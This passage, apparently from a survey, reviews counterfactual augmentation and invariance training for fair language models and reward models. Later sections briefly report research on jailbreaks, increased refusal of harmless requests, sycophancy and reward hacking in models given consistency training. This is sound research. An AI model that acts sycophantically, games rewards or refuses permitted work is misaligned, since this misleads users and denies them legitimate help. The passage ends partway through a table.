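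The approach also works when the output is a written answer instead of a label. In *COFFEQA*, Kehelella and Dutta (2026) edited passages so that the same question had a different answer, then trained a small model on both the original and edited passages. With 32 pairs, this model gave exactly the right answer 8.77 percentage points more often on a trivia benchmark than a model trained only on the originals.

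### Training on answers that change

Kaushik and colleagues had crowd workers rewrite movie reviews to reverse the verdict, so the two reviews in each pair had different labels. A linear classifier trained on about 1,700 originals correctly classified 80.0 percent of other originals but only 51.0 percent of rewritten reviews, no better than guessing. Training on the originals and rewrites together raised these figures to 83.7 and 87.3 percent. Training on twice as many originals and no rewrites gave 85.1 and 54.3 percent, so the extra reviews alone don't explain the improvement on rewritten reviews.

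A model trained on rewrites has an advantage on a test set rewritten by the same pool of workers. But Kaushik and colleagues also tested the models on Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews, and training on the combined data almost always gave better results than training on the same number of originals. On Amazon reviews, BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0 to 85.1 percent. One of the five model types did slightly worse.

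Their other task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. If the premise is that students are inside a lecture hall, "Students are indoors" follows and "Students are on the soccer field" contradicts it. The answer should depend on both sentences, but the people who wrote the original dataset, SNLI, had habits, such as using "no" and "never" in contradictions, that let a model guess many answers from the hypothesis alone.

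For each original pair of sentences, workers rewrote the hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels, and separately rewrote the premise in the same way. This made five versions of each example, including the original. Three of them had the same hypothesis, each with a different label, just as every salary in the discriminatory loan data appears with both decisions.

Kaushik and colleagues then trained a network that saw only the hypotheses. With the full original dataset of about 500,000 examples, it was right on 69.0 percent of ordinary test examples. With only 8,300 unedited examples, accuracy fell to 60.2 percent because there was less data. With the same number of examples, but a mix of original and rewritten ones, it fell much further, to 44.0 percent. With rewritten examples alone, accuracy was 32.4 percent, below the 34.7 percent that always choosing the most common label would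 have scored, so the hypothesis no longer helped the network predict the label.

BERT received both sentences as input. Training it on the mixed data rather than on 8,300 unedited examples lowered its accuracy on ordinary test examples from 77.8 to 73.5 percent, but raised its accuracy on examples with rewritten premises from 44.6 to 64.6 percent.

Kaushik and colleagues also tested whether models could recognize the edited texts, since a model that can do so could learn separate rules for originals and copies. BERT distinguished original reviews from rewritten ones with 77.3 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In the inference data, it scored 64.8 percent for rewritten premises and 69.7 percent for rewritten hypotheses, compared with 66.7 percent for always answering "rewritten." The concern that a model could recognize the copies in the loan data is therefore realistic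 for at least some kinds of text, even when people do the editing.

### More contrast, less variety

The inference results look less impressive on text from other sources. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on the same 8,300 original and rewritten examples and, separately, on 8,300 ordinary ones. They tested both versions on MNLI, a dataset for the same task that draws on ten kinds of writing. The rewritten examples gave no advantage. Adding them to the 1,700 originals they came from did help, but so would adding more ordinary data.

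The rewrites hurt performance on one test, which adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. This introduces the word "not" without changing the correct answer. The model trained on rewrites did worse than the one trained on ordinary examples, and worse even than a model trained on the 1,700 originals alone. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the old association between negation and contradiction.

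They also counted distinct four-word sequences. The ordinary examples contained about 60,200 and the mixed data only 42,500, since an edited copy repeats most of its original. A pair is informative about the edited words because everything else stays the same, but that also means it adds little other language. Writing a new example takes crowd workers about as long as editing an old one, so Huang and colleagues saw no clear reason to pay for edits for general training.

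*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers a more specific explanation. Suppose the premise describes a lady with her two children, who are eating pizza, and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something". A worker makes the hypothesis false by changing "eating" to "drinking". Only the verb differs between the two versions. "Two" appears once with each label, so the pair doesn't teach the model to use it, and the model may miss the error when another hypothesis mentions "three children". Training on unedited examples might have taught it to check numbers.

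In a simple linear model, the features that counterfactual edits change determine which features the model learns to use. Relevant features have a stable relationship with the label, while the relationship between irrelevant features and the label can change on new data. If the edits change all the relevant features to the values they would have under the opposite label, the trained model gives the irrelevant ones zero weight, which is ideal. But if the edits change only some of the relevant features, the model also drops the rest, because they look just like irrelevant ones. When the edited features carry too small a share of the useful information, the model makes larger errors than one trained without edits.

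To see whether this happens in practice, Joshi and He sorted the edits in the inference data by type, such as inserting words, replacing single words, changing numbers or adding a negation. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of one type and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 unedited examples. The model trained on insertions scored 79.3 percent on new insertions, about four points above the comparison model. But it scored only 67.8 percent on single-word replacements and 55.0 percent on negations, while the comparison model scored 75.2 and 69.3 percent.

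But training on replaced phrases, a broad category, carried over fairly well to other types of edit. In a second dataset, of yes-or-no questions about a paragraph, training on single-word replacements improved accuracy on changed numbers from 61.0 to 70.8 percent. When Joshi and He kept the number of training examples fixed and added more types of edit, accuracy on MNLI rose.

This explains much of why the results are mixed. In the inference data, edits helped on MNLI only below about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, ordinary data kept adding new kinds of useful features, while the workers mostly repeated the same kinds of edits. A better pretrained model also had less to gain. The edited data barely changed BERT's accuracy on MNLI (60.2 percent, against 59.7 without edits) and lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8 to 70.0. Joshi and He confirmed the problem with negation too. Contradictions made up an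 even larger share of the hypotheses with negation words after editing than before.

The discriminatory loan dataset is an extreme case of incomplete editing. In each pair, the gender changes and the decision reverses but the salary stays the same, so salary becomes the feature the model neglects.

### Testing one word at a time

A developer can check whether a word predicts the output without training a model. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a simple test. Count the n examples that contain the word, find the share p̂ that have a given label, and compare it with the share p₀ that we would expect if the word carried no information:

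z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

A z far from zero means chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. In the original loan data, the bank approved 80 percent of the men and 60 percent of all applicants, so z for the men is 0.2/√(0.24/100), or about 4.1. When the copies keep their decisions, z falls to 0. When the developer approves every man and rejects every woman, z rises to about 14.1. The test can therefore tell the two augmented datasets apart, which a count of men and women could not. An auditor who can match each request with its twin can use a more sensitive test that looks only at the pairs whose outputs differ.

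Gardner and colleagues designed the test for tasks meant to measure language understanding, where they argue that no single word should predict the label. "Amazing" is more common in positive reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can be sarcastic or follow a "not". They ran the test on all 28,000 words in SNLI and found far more suspicious words than earlier methods had. These included "for" and "to", which are only slightly more common with one label but occur so often that chance can't explain the difference.

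Even these weak patterns seem to affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI single words with no context. On average, the model's probability for a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the words with the highest z for that label than for the words with the lowest. But real inputs are not single words, so the model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

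Whether editing removes such a pattern depends on what they call edit sensitivity, the probability k that an edit changes the label, given that the edited text contains a particular word. Suppose 80 percent of the reviews with "amazing" are positive, and the edits leave the word in place. If edits reverse the label with probability k regardless of what it was, the positive share among the edited reviews is

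0.8(1 − k) + 0.2k

This is 80 percent if the label never changes, 50 percent if it changes half the time, and 20 percent if it always changes. So edits that always reverse the label produce an equally strong pattern in the opposite direction.

The general result adds two quantities. One is the original bias b, which Gardner and colleagues model as the probability that a person collecting data discards an example because the word appears with an unexpected label. A bias of one half makes "amazing" positive in two thirds of reviews, and collecting more reviews in the same way doesn't help. The other is f, the probability that an edit adds the word or removes it. In the edited data, the word stops predicting the label exactly when

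b(1 − f)(1 − 2k) = 0

There are three ways to satisfy this condition: the data had no bias to begin with, every edit adds or removes the word, or the label changes in half the edits. Only the last is practical, since nobody can add every missing word to every text.

The proof assumes that the words, the edits and the label changes are independent of one another, and Gardner and colleagues admit that no human editing of real language can meet these conditions. Words come in phrases, and people choose which words to edit based on how those words affect the label. If the assumptions fail, edits with a sensitivity of one half can leave the bias in place, and edits to unbiased data can introduce new bias. Gardner and colleagues recommend treating the result as a guideline and measuring the edited data.

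They did this for two existing sets of expert edits. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a paragraph, the median sensitivity across words was 0.429, and after editing, almost no word predicted the answer better than chance would allow. In the IMDb movie reviews, the sensitivity was 1.00 because every edit reversed the review's verdict, and the edited reviews had patterns as strong as those in the originals.

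This is consistent with the results of Kaushik and colleagues, whose edits also reversed every verdict but made models rely less on genre. Gardner and colleagues analyzed only the edited texts, while the models had trained on both versions, whose opposite patterns cancel out. Similarly, the loan data are balanced only when the developer combines the original requests with the copies.

Not every dataset should aim for a sensitivity of one half. The bank wants salary to keep predicting its decisions and only gender to stop.

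### Combining both kinds of pairs

A developer can use same-output pairs for features the model should ignore and different-output pairs for features it should use. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that the chatbot can learn to produce better ones. Reward models often give higher scores to long or neatly formatted answers, whatever their content. The researchers edited the answers instead of the prompts.

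They had a language model make an answer better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and labeled the better version as the winner. They then attached some of the same pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labeled them as ties, since neither version answers it. If Δ is the difference between the scores of the two answers, the training penalties are

winner: −log σ(Δ)

tie: −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

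where σ converts a score difference into a probability. The penalty for the winner keeps falling as Δ grows, and the penalty for the tie is lowest when Δ is zero. These are the same two lessons as in the loan data, where opposite decisions push the gap toward infinity and equal decisions push it toward zero.

This training raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter model from 81.2 to 87.8 percent on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. Srivastava and colleagues also trained a version without the ties, which did worse than every version with them, both on RewardBench and on a test with reworded inputs and irrelevant additions.

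## Training a model to answer both versions alike

Ordinary training on same-output pairs compares each prediction with its own label but does not compare the two predictions with each other, so a gap between them can remain. A developer can instead measure this counterfactual gap during training and penalize the model for it.

### Penalizing the gap

Garg and colleagues did this in 2018 for a classifier that detects toxic comments. Their ordinary model gave "Some people are gay" a 98 percent chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2 percent chance. They created counterfactuals by swapping identity words like these, and defined the gap for a comment x as

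gap(x) = average over x′ of |f(x) − f(x′)|

where f(x) is the predicted probability that x is toxic and x′ is one of its counterfactuals. During training, they added a second term to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

J measures the error on the label y, g(x) is the prediction in log-odds, and x′ is a randomly chosen counterfactual of x. The weight λ sets how heavily training penalizes a gap between g(x) and g(x′), and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

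For the sentences about gay and straight people, the log-odds are about 3.9 and −3.9, so the penalty at λ = 1 is 7.8. Calling the first sentence toxic with 98 percent confidence when its label is "nontoxic" adds only 3.9 to the loss. The model can avoid the penalty by giving both sentences the same score, and the labels then determine that score.

Garg and colleagues compared the penalty with two simpler methods: plain augmentation with copied labels, and replacing every identity word with the same placeholder so the classifier couldn't tell which group a comment mentioned. They trained on Wikipedia comments using 35 identity words, held others out, and measured fairness on comments from a different forum. The first two columns below show the gap on short nontoxic comments, where the choice of identity word should rarely matter. The last two show how much accuracy differs between identity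 words, first for toxic comments (the true positive rate) and then for nontoxic ones (the true negative rate).

| Method | Gap, training words | Gap, unseen words | Difference in true positive rates | Difference in true negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.082 | 0.084 |
| Placeholder | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.114 | 0.039 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.083 | 0.065 |
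| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.039 |

On the words used in training, the penalty nearly eliminated the gap, while augmentation hardly reduced it. Overall performance was about the same for every method. Replacing the words with a placeholder guarantees a gap of zero, but the model trained that way gave both example sentences a 61 percent chance of being toxic, presumably because the placeholder took on the negative associations of every word it replaced. A model trained with the penalty at λ = 5 gave both sentences a 14 percent chance.

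The improvement barely carried over to identity words that the model hadn't trained on, where the penalty reduced the gap only from 0.091 to 0.084. Training had made the embeddings of 35 words very similar, which doesn't help with words outside that list. The problem persists in newer models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) penalized Llama models for giving different outputs for rewordings of the same prompt. This made them more consistent on the wordings used in training, but the advantage disappeared on new wordings and tasks.

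The penalty also made the classifier's performance on toxic comments vary more across groups. Some comments are toxic only because of the group they mention. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a model that scores them alike will get one of them wrong. Garg and colleagues examined 83 toxic comments that the ordinary model had caught and the model with λ = 5 had missed. They judged that 27 of these had asymmetric counterfactuals.

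They tried to avoid the problem by applying the penalty only to nontoxic comments, where equal scores are usually right. But the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. Once "gay" and "straight" have nearly the same embedding, the classifier can't distinguish them in an insult either.

A direct penalty requires counterfactual pairs, which are hard to produce for an attribute like the overall mood of a review. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) developed penalties that need only ordinary data in which the attribute is recorded, and showed that the right one depends on how the label arose. When readers vote on whether a review is helpful, the text causes the label. Predictions should then have the same distribution for every value of the attribute (demographic parity), unless selection into the data depended on both the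 attribute and the label. When a reviewer picks a star rating and writes text to explain it, the label causes the text, and the distributions need to match only among reviews with the same rating. In tests on Amazon reviews, the right penalty made BERT less sensitive to swapped adjectives, but the wrong one could make it more sensitive than no penalty. Even the right penalty doesn't guarantee invariance, because predictions can have the same distribution in two groups and still differ within individual counterfactual pairs.

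### Why reinforcement learning can widen the gap

A toxicity classifier's outputs are numbers, which are easy to compare, but a chatbot's answers are free text and only have to match in substance. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, take this to mean that the answers to the two prompts should be about equally likely to contain any given conclusion, recommendation, assumption or tone. No general formula can extract these from the text, so they compare the scores that a reward model gives the answers.

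In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes several answers to a prompt and the reward model scores each one. GRPO then standardizes each score r within its group,

z = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

and makes answers with a positive z more likely.

Suppose a man asks how to improve his loan request and gets answers that score 10, 8 and 6, while a woman who asks the same question gets answers that score 4, 2 and 0. Standardizing each set of scores separately turns both into 1.2, 0 and −1.2, so the training signal doesn't reflect that the man got much better answers.

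Training can also create a difference between the answers to the two versions. If the reward model gives higher scores to a warm tone when the prompt mentions a woman and to a direct list when it mentions a man, the chatbot learns to write differently for each.

Demir and colleagues tested the Skywork reward model for this kind of sensitivity. They had a chatbot answer both prompts of each pair, kept the answers with no gender or race words to swap, and scored each one under both prompts. The same answer scored 0.24 points higher on average when the prompt mentioned a man rather than a woman, and also when it mentioned a white person rather than a Black person. The male prompt gave the higher score 74 percent of the time, and the white prompt 69 percent.

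A constant bonus for men has no effect on GRPO, because standardization removes it, but this bonus wasn't constant. Answers written for the male prompt scored 0.38 points higher under the male prompt than under the female one, while answers written for the female prompt scored only 0.09 points higher under the male prompt. Half the difference between these figures, about 0.15 points, is a bonus for answers that match their own prompt. The equivalent bonus for race is about 0.09 points. GRPO does respond to this matching bonus, which encourages the chatbot to tailor its answers to the user's gender or race.

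Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, found a much larger effect when they put the identity statement in the answer instead of the prompt. They trained reward models on legal advice from Reddit, where upvotes showed which answers readers preferred. Given two copies of the same answer, a model based on Llama 2 7B preferred the copy with "I am a woman" added at the start 98.8 percent of the time. Adding the sentence to the worse of two different answers reduced the model's accuracy by 18 percentage points, from 79 percent.

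These reward models favored women over men, while Skywork gave higher scores under male prompts. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but Kumar and colleagues' other results suggest that the direction of the bias depends on the preference data. They trained several base models with different initial preferences on the same Reddit data, and all of them ended up favoring "I am a woman". Reward models trained on a dataset of machine-written answers from the AI company Anthropic preferred answers with no identity statement.

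Kumar and colleagues reduced the effect with a form of CDA. They added three copies of each training example, with randomly chosen identity statements before the answers and the readers' original preference unchanged. The model's preference between "I am a woman" and "I am a man" fell close to zero, with little loss of accuracy. Training on statements about race also helped with statements about gender, though less than training on gender itself. The training transferred better than Garg and colleagues found, perhaps because all the statements have the same form.

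### Four ways to connect the two prompts

Demir and colleagues leave the reward model as it is and change how the chatbot learns from it. Their four methods all make some comparison across the pair, which ordinary GRPO lacks. (*Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, from 2025, also adapts GRPO, with the aim of giving users the same information regardless of characteristics such as gender.)

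The first method, Response Matching, applies something like Garg and colleagues' penalty to each word of the answer. Let qₜ and qₜ′ be the chatbot's probabilities for the next word under the two prompts, given the same answer so far. The loss becomes

loss = GRPO loss + λ · average over t of D(qₜ, qₜ′)

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. This is stricter than it needs to be, because it also penalizes harmless differences in titles and pronouns.

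Reward Symmetrization compares scores instead of words. A word-list program, τ, swaps the gendered or racial words in an answer y. The reward model scores the original under its own prompt x and the swapped copy under the other prompt x′, and training uses the average:

½ [r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y))]

Averaging an answer's scores under the two prompts lowers the reward for an answer that scores well under only one, but it doesn't penalize the difference between the scores. An answer that scores 10 under one prompt and 2 under the other averages 6, so it beats an answer that scores 5 under both.

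The third method, Reward Expectation Matching, penalizes the difference between the average scores. If μ is the expected score of answers to the first prompt and μ′ that of answers to the second, it minimizes

½ (μ − μ′)²

GRPO needs a reward for each individual answer, so Demir and colleagues convert this penalty into a correction. For answer i to the first prompt, the training reward is

zᵢ − α (m₋ᵢ − m′)(rᵢ − m₋ᵢ)

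where zᵢ is the ordinary standardized score, rᵢ is the raw score, m₋ᵢ is the average raw score of the other answers to the same prompt, and m′ is the average for the other prompt. The first bracket estimates the gap between the prompts, and the second measures how far this answer is above or below the rest of its group. Leaving answer i out of the average keeps its own score from influencing the estimated gap, which would bias the update. The constant α sets the strength of the correction.

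Suppose the other answers to the man average 6 and the answers to the woman average 4. With α = 0.1, an answer to the man that scores 8 loses 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4 from its reward. Likewise, an answer to the woman that scores 6 gains 0.4 if the other answers to her average 4. The correction therefore narrows the gap both by encouraging the best answers to the woman and by discouraging the best answers to the man. The ordinary GRPO reward counteracts the second effect because it still favors good answers to both prompts.

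The comparison between μ and μ′ is flawed because reward models learn only from the difference between two answers' scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 points to every score for one prompt would leave the training loss unchanged, so a reward model can rank the answers to each prompt sensibly while scoring one prompt's answers higher overall than another's. If a chatbot gives a man and a woman identical answers, but the reward model adds 0.24 points whenever the prompt mentions a man, Reward Expectation Matching will train the chatbot to correct a difference in treatment that doesn't exist.

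Transformed Reward Expectation Matching solves this by scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt. For the woman's prompt, it compares the answers written for her with the answers written for the man, after τ has changed the gendered words to refer to a woman. It then does the reverse under the man's prompt. If y is an answer to x and y′ an answer to x′, the method minimizes

½ (E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½ (E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

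where E is the average over answers that the chatbot might give. Any points that the reward model adds for one prompt appear on both sides of a subtraction and cancel. The bonus for tailored answers doesn't cancel, because only the answers written for that prompt receive it. So the method targets the part of the reward model's sensitivity that GRPO would otherwise pass on to the chatbot.

Equal average scores don't guarantee that the model answers both versions alike, because a warm, vague reply and a blunt, useful one could earn the same reward. The swap program also has the usual weaknesses of a word list, such as leaving names unchanged.

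### What the training achieved

Demir and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never mention people, so that it would begin with as little bias as possible. They also built 2,582 counterfactual pairs from public collections of questions. The pairs covered only two races (Black and white) and two genders (female and male). For reinforcement learning, they used the pairs they had labeled "invariant", meaning that the attribute shouldn't affect the answer.

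They tested the resulting chatbots on multiple-choice questions and yes-or-no decisions, and had three language models judge longer answers. The models assessed whether an answer's advice, tone or assumptions about the user's abilities would change with the attribute, and whether the answer commented on the attribute for no reason.

Plain GRPO made the chatbot more helpful but less even-handed. It had the largest gap on DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, and judges rated it lowest on all four criteria. It also had the lowest accuracy on questions from the Difference Awareness benchmark that call for equal treatment. The four alternatives reached about the same reward as plain GRPO on prompts that mention no one, so narrowing the gap reduced helpfulness little, at least as the reward model measured it.

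The judges gave Transformed Reward Expectation Matching the highest ratings. Its remaining faults were mostly disclaimers and unnecessary remarks about the user's identity. Reward Symmetrization reduced stereotypes but added paragraphs of demographic commentary, possibly because such paragraphs score well under both prompts.

Response Matching did well on the multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests but did much worse on longer answers. In one example, the researchers asked a chatbot trained with this method about the role of a male "change management executive" and then a female one. The answer about the man described ordinary management work, such as planning, training and handling risk, while the answer about the woman described a job largely about gender inclusion. Yet the average divergence between the next-word probabilities for the two versions was only 0.007.

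The method compares the two prompts only after the same opening words. Once the chatbot has written that a job involves "gender inclusivity", it is likely to continue similarly under either prompt, so the penalty stays small even when its full answers to the two prompts differ. A yes-or-no test can't detect this because the answer ends after one word. BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, also failed to reveal the problem, since plain GRPO looked less biased on it than the starting model even though its longer answers had become worse on every criterion.

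The judges' ratings have weaknesses too. Each judge saw one answer at a time and had to imagine the other version of the prompt, and their chance-corrected agreement was only fair. Averaging over many answers reduces the noise but wouldn't correct a bias that all three judges share.

Every method slowed the growth of the gap, but none prevented it. Reward Expectation Matching still ended with a DiscrimEval gap far above that of the starting model, which was even-handed but not very helpful. Doubling α in the transformed version narrowed the gap further but lowered both the rewards and the judges' ratings. When Demir and colleagues added prompts for which the attribute does matter, the DiscrimEval gap grew as much with their methods as with plain GRPO, although the judges still preferred the longer answers from their methods. All these results come from one small chatbot and one reward model,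 so they don't show how much reinforcement learning widens the gap in larger systems.

### Copying the answer to a clean prompt

Demir and colleagues' methods treat the two prompts symmetrically, whereas consistency training uses the answer to one as the target for the other. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) start with a "clean" prompt, such as a multiple-choice question, and add an irrelevant cue to make a "wrapped" one. For example, the user might say they like a particular wrong answer, and a sycophantic model would agree even though the user is wrong.

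They tested two versions. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model answers the clean prompt, and the developer then fine-tunes it to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt. Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a prompt. It penalizes the squared distance

‖h(wrapped) − h(clean)‖²

where h stands for the activations at the words the two prompts share after the cue. A third version, introduced in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), matches attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier word.

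BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally well. BCT did better against jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. On one set of harmful requests, BCT reduced the success rate of jailbreaks against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8 to 2.9 percent, although the model also refused more harmless requests.

For a loan question, the clean prompt could omit the applicant's gender. The developer would then train the model to give men and women the answer it gives to that prompt. Demir and colleagues object that such a prompt may not exist and that the model may not answer it well. Irpan and colleagues warn that their methods can make a model consistently unsafe if its answers to clean prompts are unsafe, so they filtered their jailbreak data to prevent this.

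Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, demonstrate this risk. They trained models to have particular faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. ACT reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes to get a high score, by an average of 55 percentage points, but it increased sycophancy by 19 points. Africa and Mani explain that the sycophantic models' own answers to clean prompts often contained the fault that training was supposed to remove.

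The test most relevant to group bias used restaurant reviews in which words like "ambiance" happened to appear with certain ratings. Consistency training had no systematic effect on how much the models relied on such words. ACT tended to increase this reliance and BCT tended to reduce it, but neither effect was statistically significant.

Even when consistency training works, it may teach a model to resist useful cues as well as misleading ones. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two models with four methods, including BCT and ACT, to resist hints such as "I believe the answer is B". All four methods made the models less likely to follow wrong hints, but also less likely to follow correct ones, by about the same amount. On questions that a model got wrong without a hint, the drop for correct hints was between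 2 percentage points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for wrong hints.

The effect also depended on where the hint appeared. In training, the hint always came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved it to the end of the prompt, ACT and the attention method reduced the influence of wrong hints by less than a tenth. The experiments didn't involve gender or race, but a similar weakness would matter for loan requests, because applicants usually sign their names at the end.

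Gupta and colleagues tried to make BCT more selective by using the correct answers to choose its training targets. The models then kept more of their ability to use correct hints but became worse at resisting wrong ones. A more promising approach, which Gupta and colleagues cite from other researchers, rewards a model for correct answers and makes the hints right half the time. Models trained this way still performed well when the hint was right.

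## When the answer should depend on the attribute

Every method described so far makes a model's answers to the two inputs in a pair more alike. Some pairs, called asymmetric counterfactuals, need different answers, and the model gets worse if a method makes those answers more alike.

### Three pairs that need different answers

Suppose a 30-year-old woman tells a chatbot that she has had a sudden pain low in her abdomen since this morning, and asks what it could be. A good answer mentions appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo grows outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding. If a man sends the same message, a good answer still mentions appendicitis, but it mentions a twisted testicle instead of ectopic pregnancy. A developer who pairs the woman's prompt with the man's answer teaches the model to omit a condition that could kill her. One answer covering all three conditions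 would be safe for both, but each would have to read about a condition they can't have.

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives a legal example. A clothing store bans headwear, and the question is which item it may stop a job applicant from wearing, a baseball cap or a hijab. The correct answer is the cap, because US employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice. A model that has learned to ignore religion would treat the two alike, and a store that followed its advice could break the law.

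Insults are harder to sort. Garg and colleagues' example was "That's so gay", which has no equivalent for straight people. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2021) discusses a post that tells Mexicans to go back to their countries. The post is still hate speech if "Hispanics" replaces "Mexicans", but the label no longer fits if the replacement is "women". Whether a pair is asymmetric therefore depends on the sentence and on both groups, so a list of sensitive attributes isn't enough to determine it in advance.

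### What forced equality costs

The penalty that Garg and colleagues tested made their classifier miss some toxic comments with asymmetric counterfactuals, and none of the 20 comments that it newly got right had asymmetric counterfactuals. They point out that penalizing unequal scores only for harmless comments doesn't exclude every asymmetric pair, because a harmless comment that mentions "black power" can become toxic when the swap turns the phrase into "white power".

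Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tried to find the asymmetric pairs automatically. Their program swaps in each of 77 group words and uses the language model GPT-2 to compute how probable each version of the sentence is:

log P(x) = Σ log P(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the i-th word. It keeps a swapped sentence x′ only if P(x′) ≥ P(x), and the penalty applies only to the pairs it keeps. A sentence about terrorism is more probable with "Muslim" than with most other words because GPT-2 has absorbed the stereotype, so the program discards most of the swaps. The method uses one model's prejudice to decide where another should treat groups alike.

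The filtered penalty worked better than the simpler rule of penalizing only harmless posts. On posts from the social network Gab, a BERT classifier had an F1 score of 73.3 with no penalty, 70.0 with the simpler rule, and 73.3 with the filtered penalty. On simple template sentences, where the group should make no difference, the filtered penalty cut the gap from 1.99 to 0.87, while the simpler rule barely changed it.

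The filter is still crude. Annotators, who had all co-written the paper, chose which of two swaps better preserved a post's hatefulness, and they agreed with the filter 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The gap also shrank on stereotyped sentences, from 2.22 to 0.75. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues count this as an improvement, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of leaving such sentences alone.

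### Measuring difference awareness

Wang and colleagues argue that researchers have mostly tested language models for the wrong kind of fairness, or at least for only part of what fairness requires. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by ignoring group differences.

The eight benchmarks each contain 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Four are descriptive, meaning that the answers are matters of fact, and cover religion by country, representation in occupations, US law and claims for asylum. The other four are normative, meaning that the answers depend on values, and cover harmful assumptions, offensive statements, affirmative action and cultural appropriation. In each benchmark, half the questions should be answered by distinguishing between two groups and half by treating them equally.

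On the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, let A be the number of answers that pick the right group, B the number that pick the wrong group and C the number that treat the groups alike. On the other 1,000, let D and E be the numbers of answers that wrongly pick one group or the other. The two scores are

DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

DiffAware measures how often a model makes the distinctions it should. CtxtAware falls when the model distinguishes between groups where it shouldn't. A model that always picks a group, and picks the right one whenever there is one, scores 1 on DiffAware but only 0.5 on CtxtAware. Random guessing scores one third on both.

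In late 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests, where 1 is perfect, but seldom exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores.

Common debiasing prompts lowered DiffAware in nearly every case, most of all on the normative questions. These prompts tell a model, for example, to avoid stereotypes, or that the law forbids it to consider any protected characteristic. On factual questions, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer, after such a prompt, that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged distinctions raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware.

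The normative scores depend partly on values. One question is whether there should be a greater effort to increase the number of Black or white Americans working as management analysts, and the expected answer is Black Americans. Someone who opposes race-conscious policies would be marked wrong without having overlooked any fact. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people may reject the values behind a benchmark, and they advise against averaging the eight scores. Their questions also focus heavily on the United States and leave out medicine, which has some of the clearest cases where the answer should depend on the attribute.

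### Do models lack the knowledge?

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for the low scores. They propose that models can recognize relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier, much as people answer an easy question in place of a hard one.

The remedy has two steps. The model first reads two principles from the philosopher John Rawls, one about equal liberty and one about arranging inequalities to benefit the least advantaged, and labels the question "liberty" or "difference" according to which applies. It then answers the question using that label.

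Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on the four normative benchmarks, comparing the two-stage method with direct answers, debiasing prompts, the two principles alone and a pair of solved examples. The two-stage method had the highest DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the score on harmful assumptions rose from 17 to 42 percent, while accuracy on the equal-treatment questions hardly changed.

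The results were different for the affirmative action questions. The table shows GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on each half of that benchmark. The last column is calculated from the DiffAware and overall accuracy figures that Zhang and colleagues report. The debiasing row averages three follow-up prompts, one of which only repeats the question.

| Method | Correct when a distinction is right | Correct when equal treatment is right |
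|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 77% | 44% |
| Debiasing prompts | 25% | 91% |
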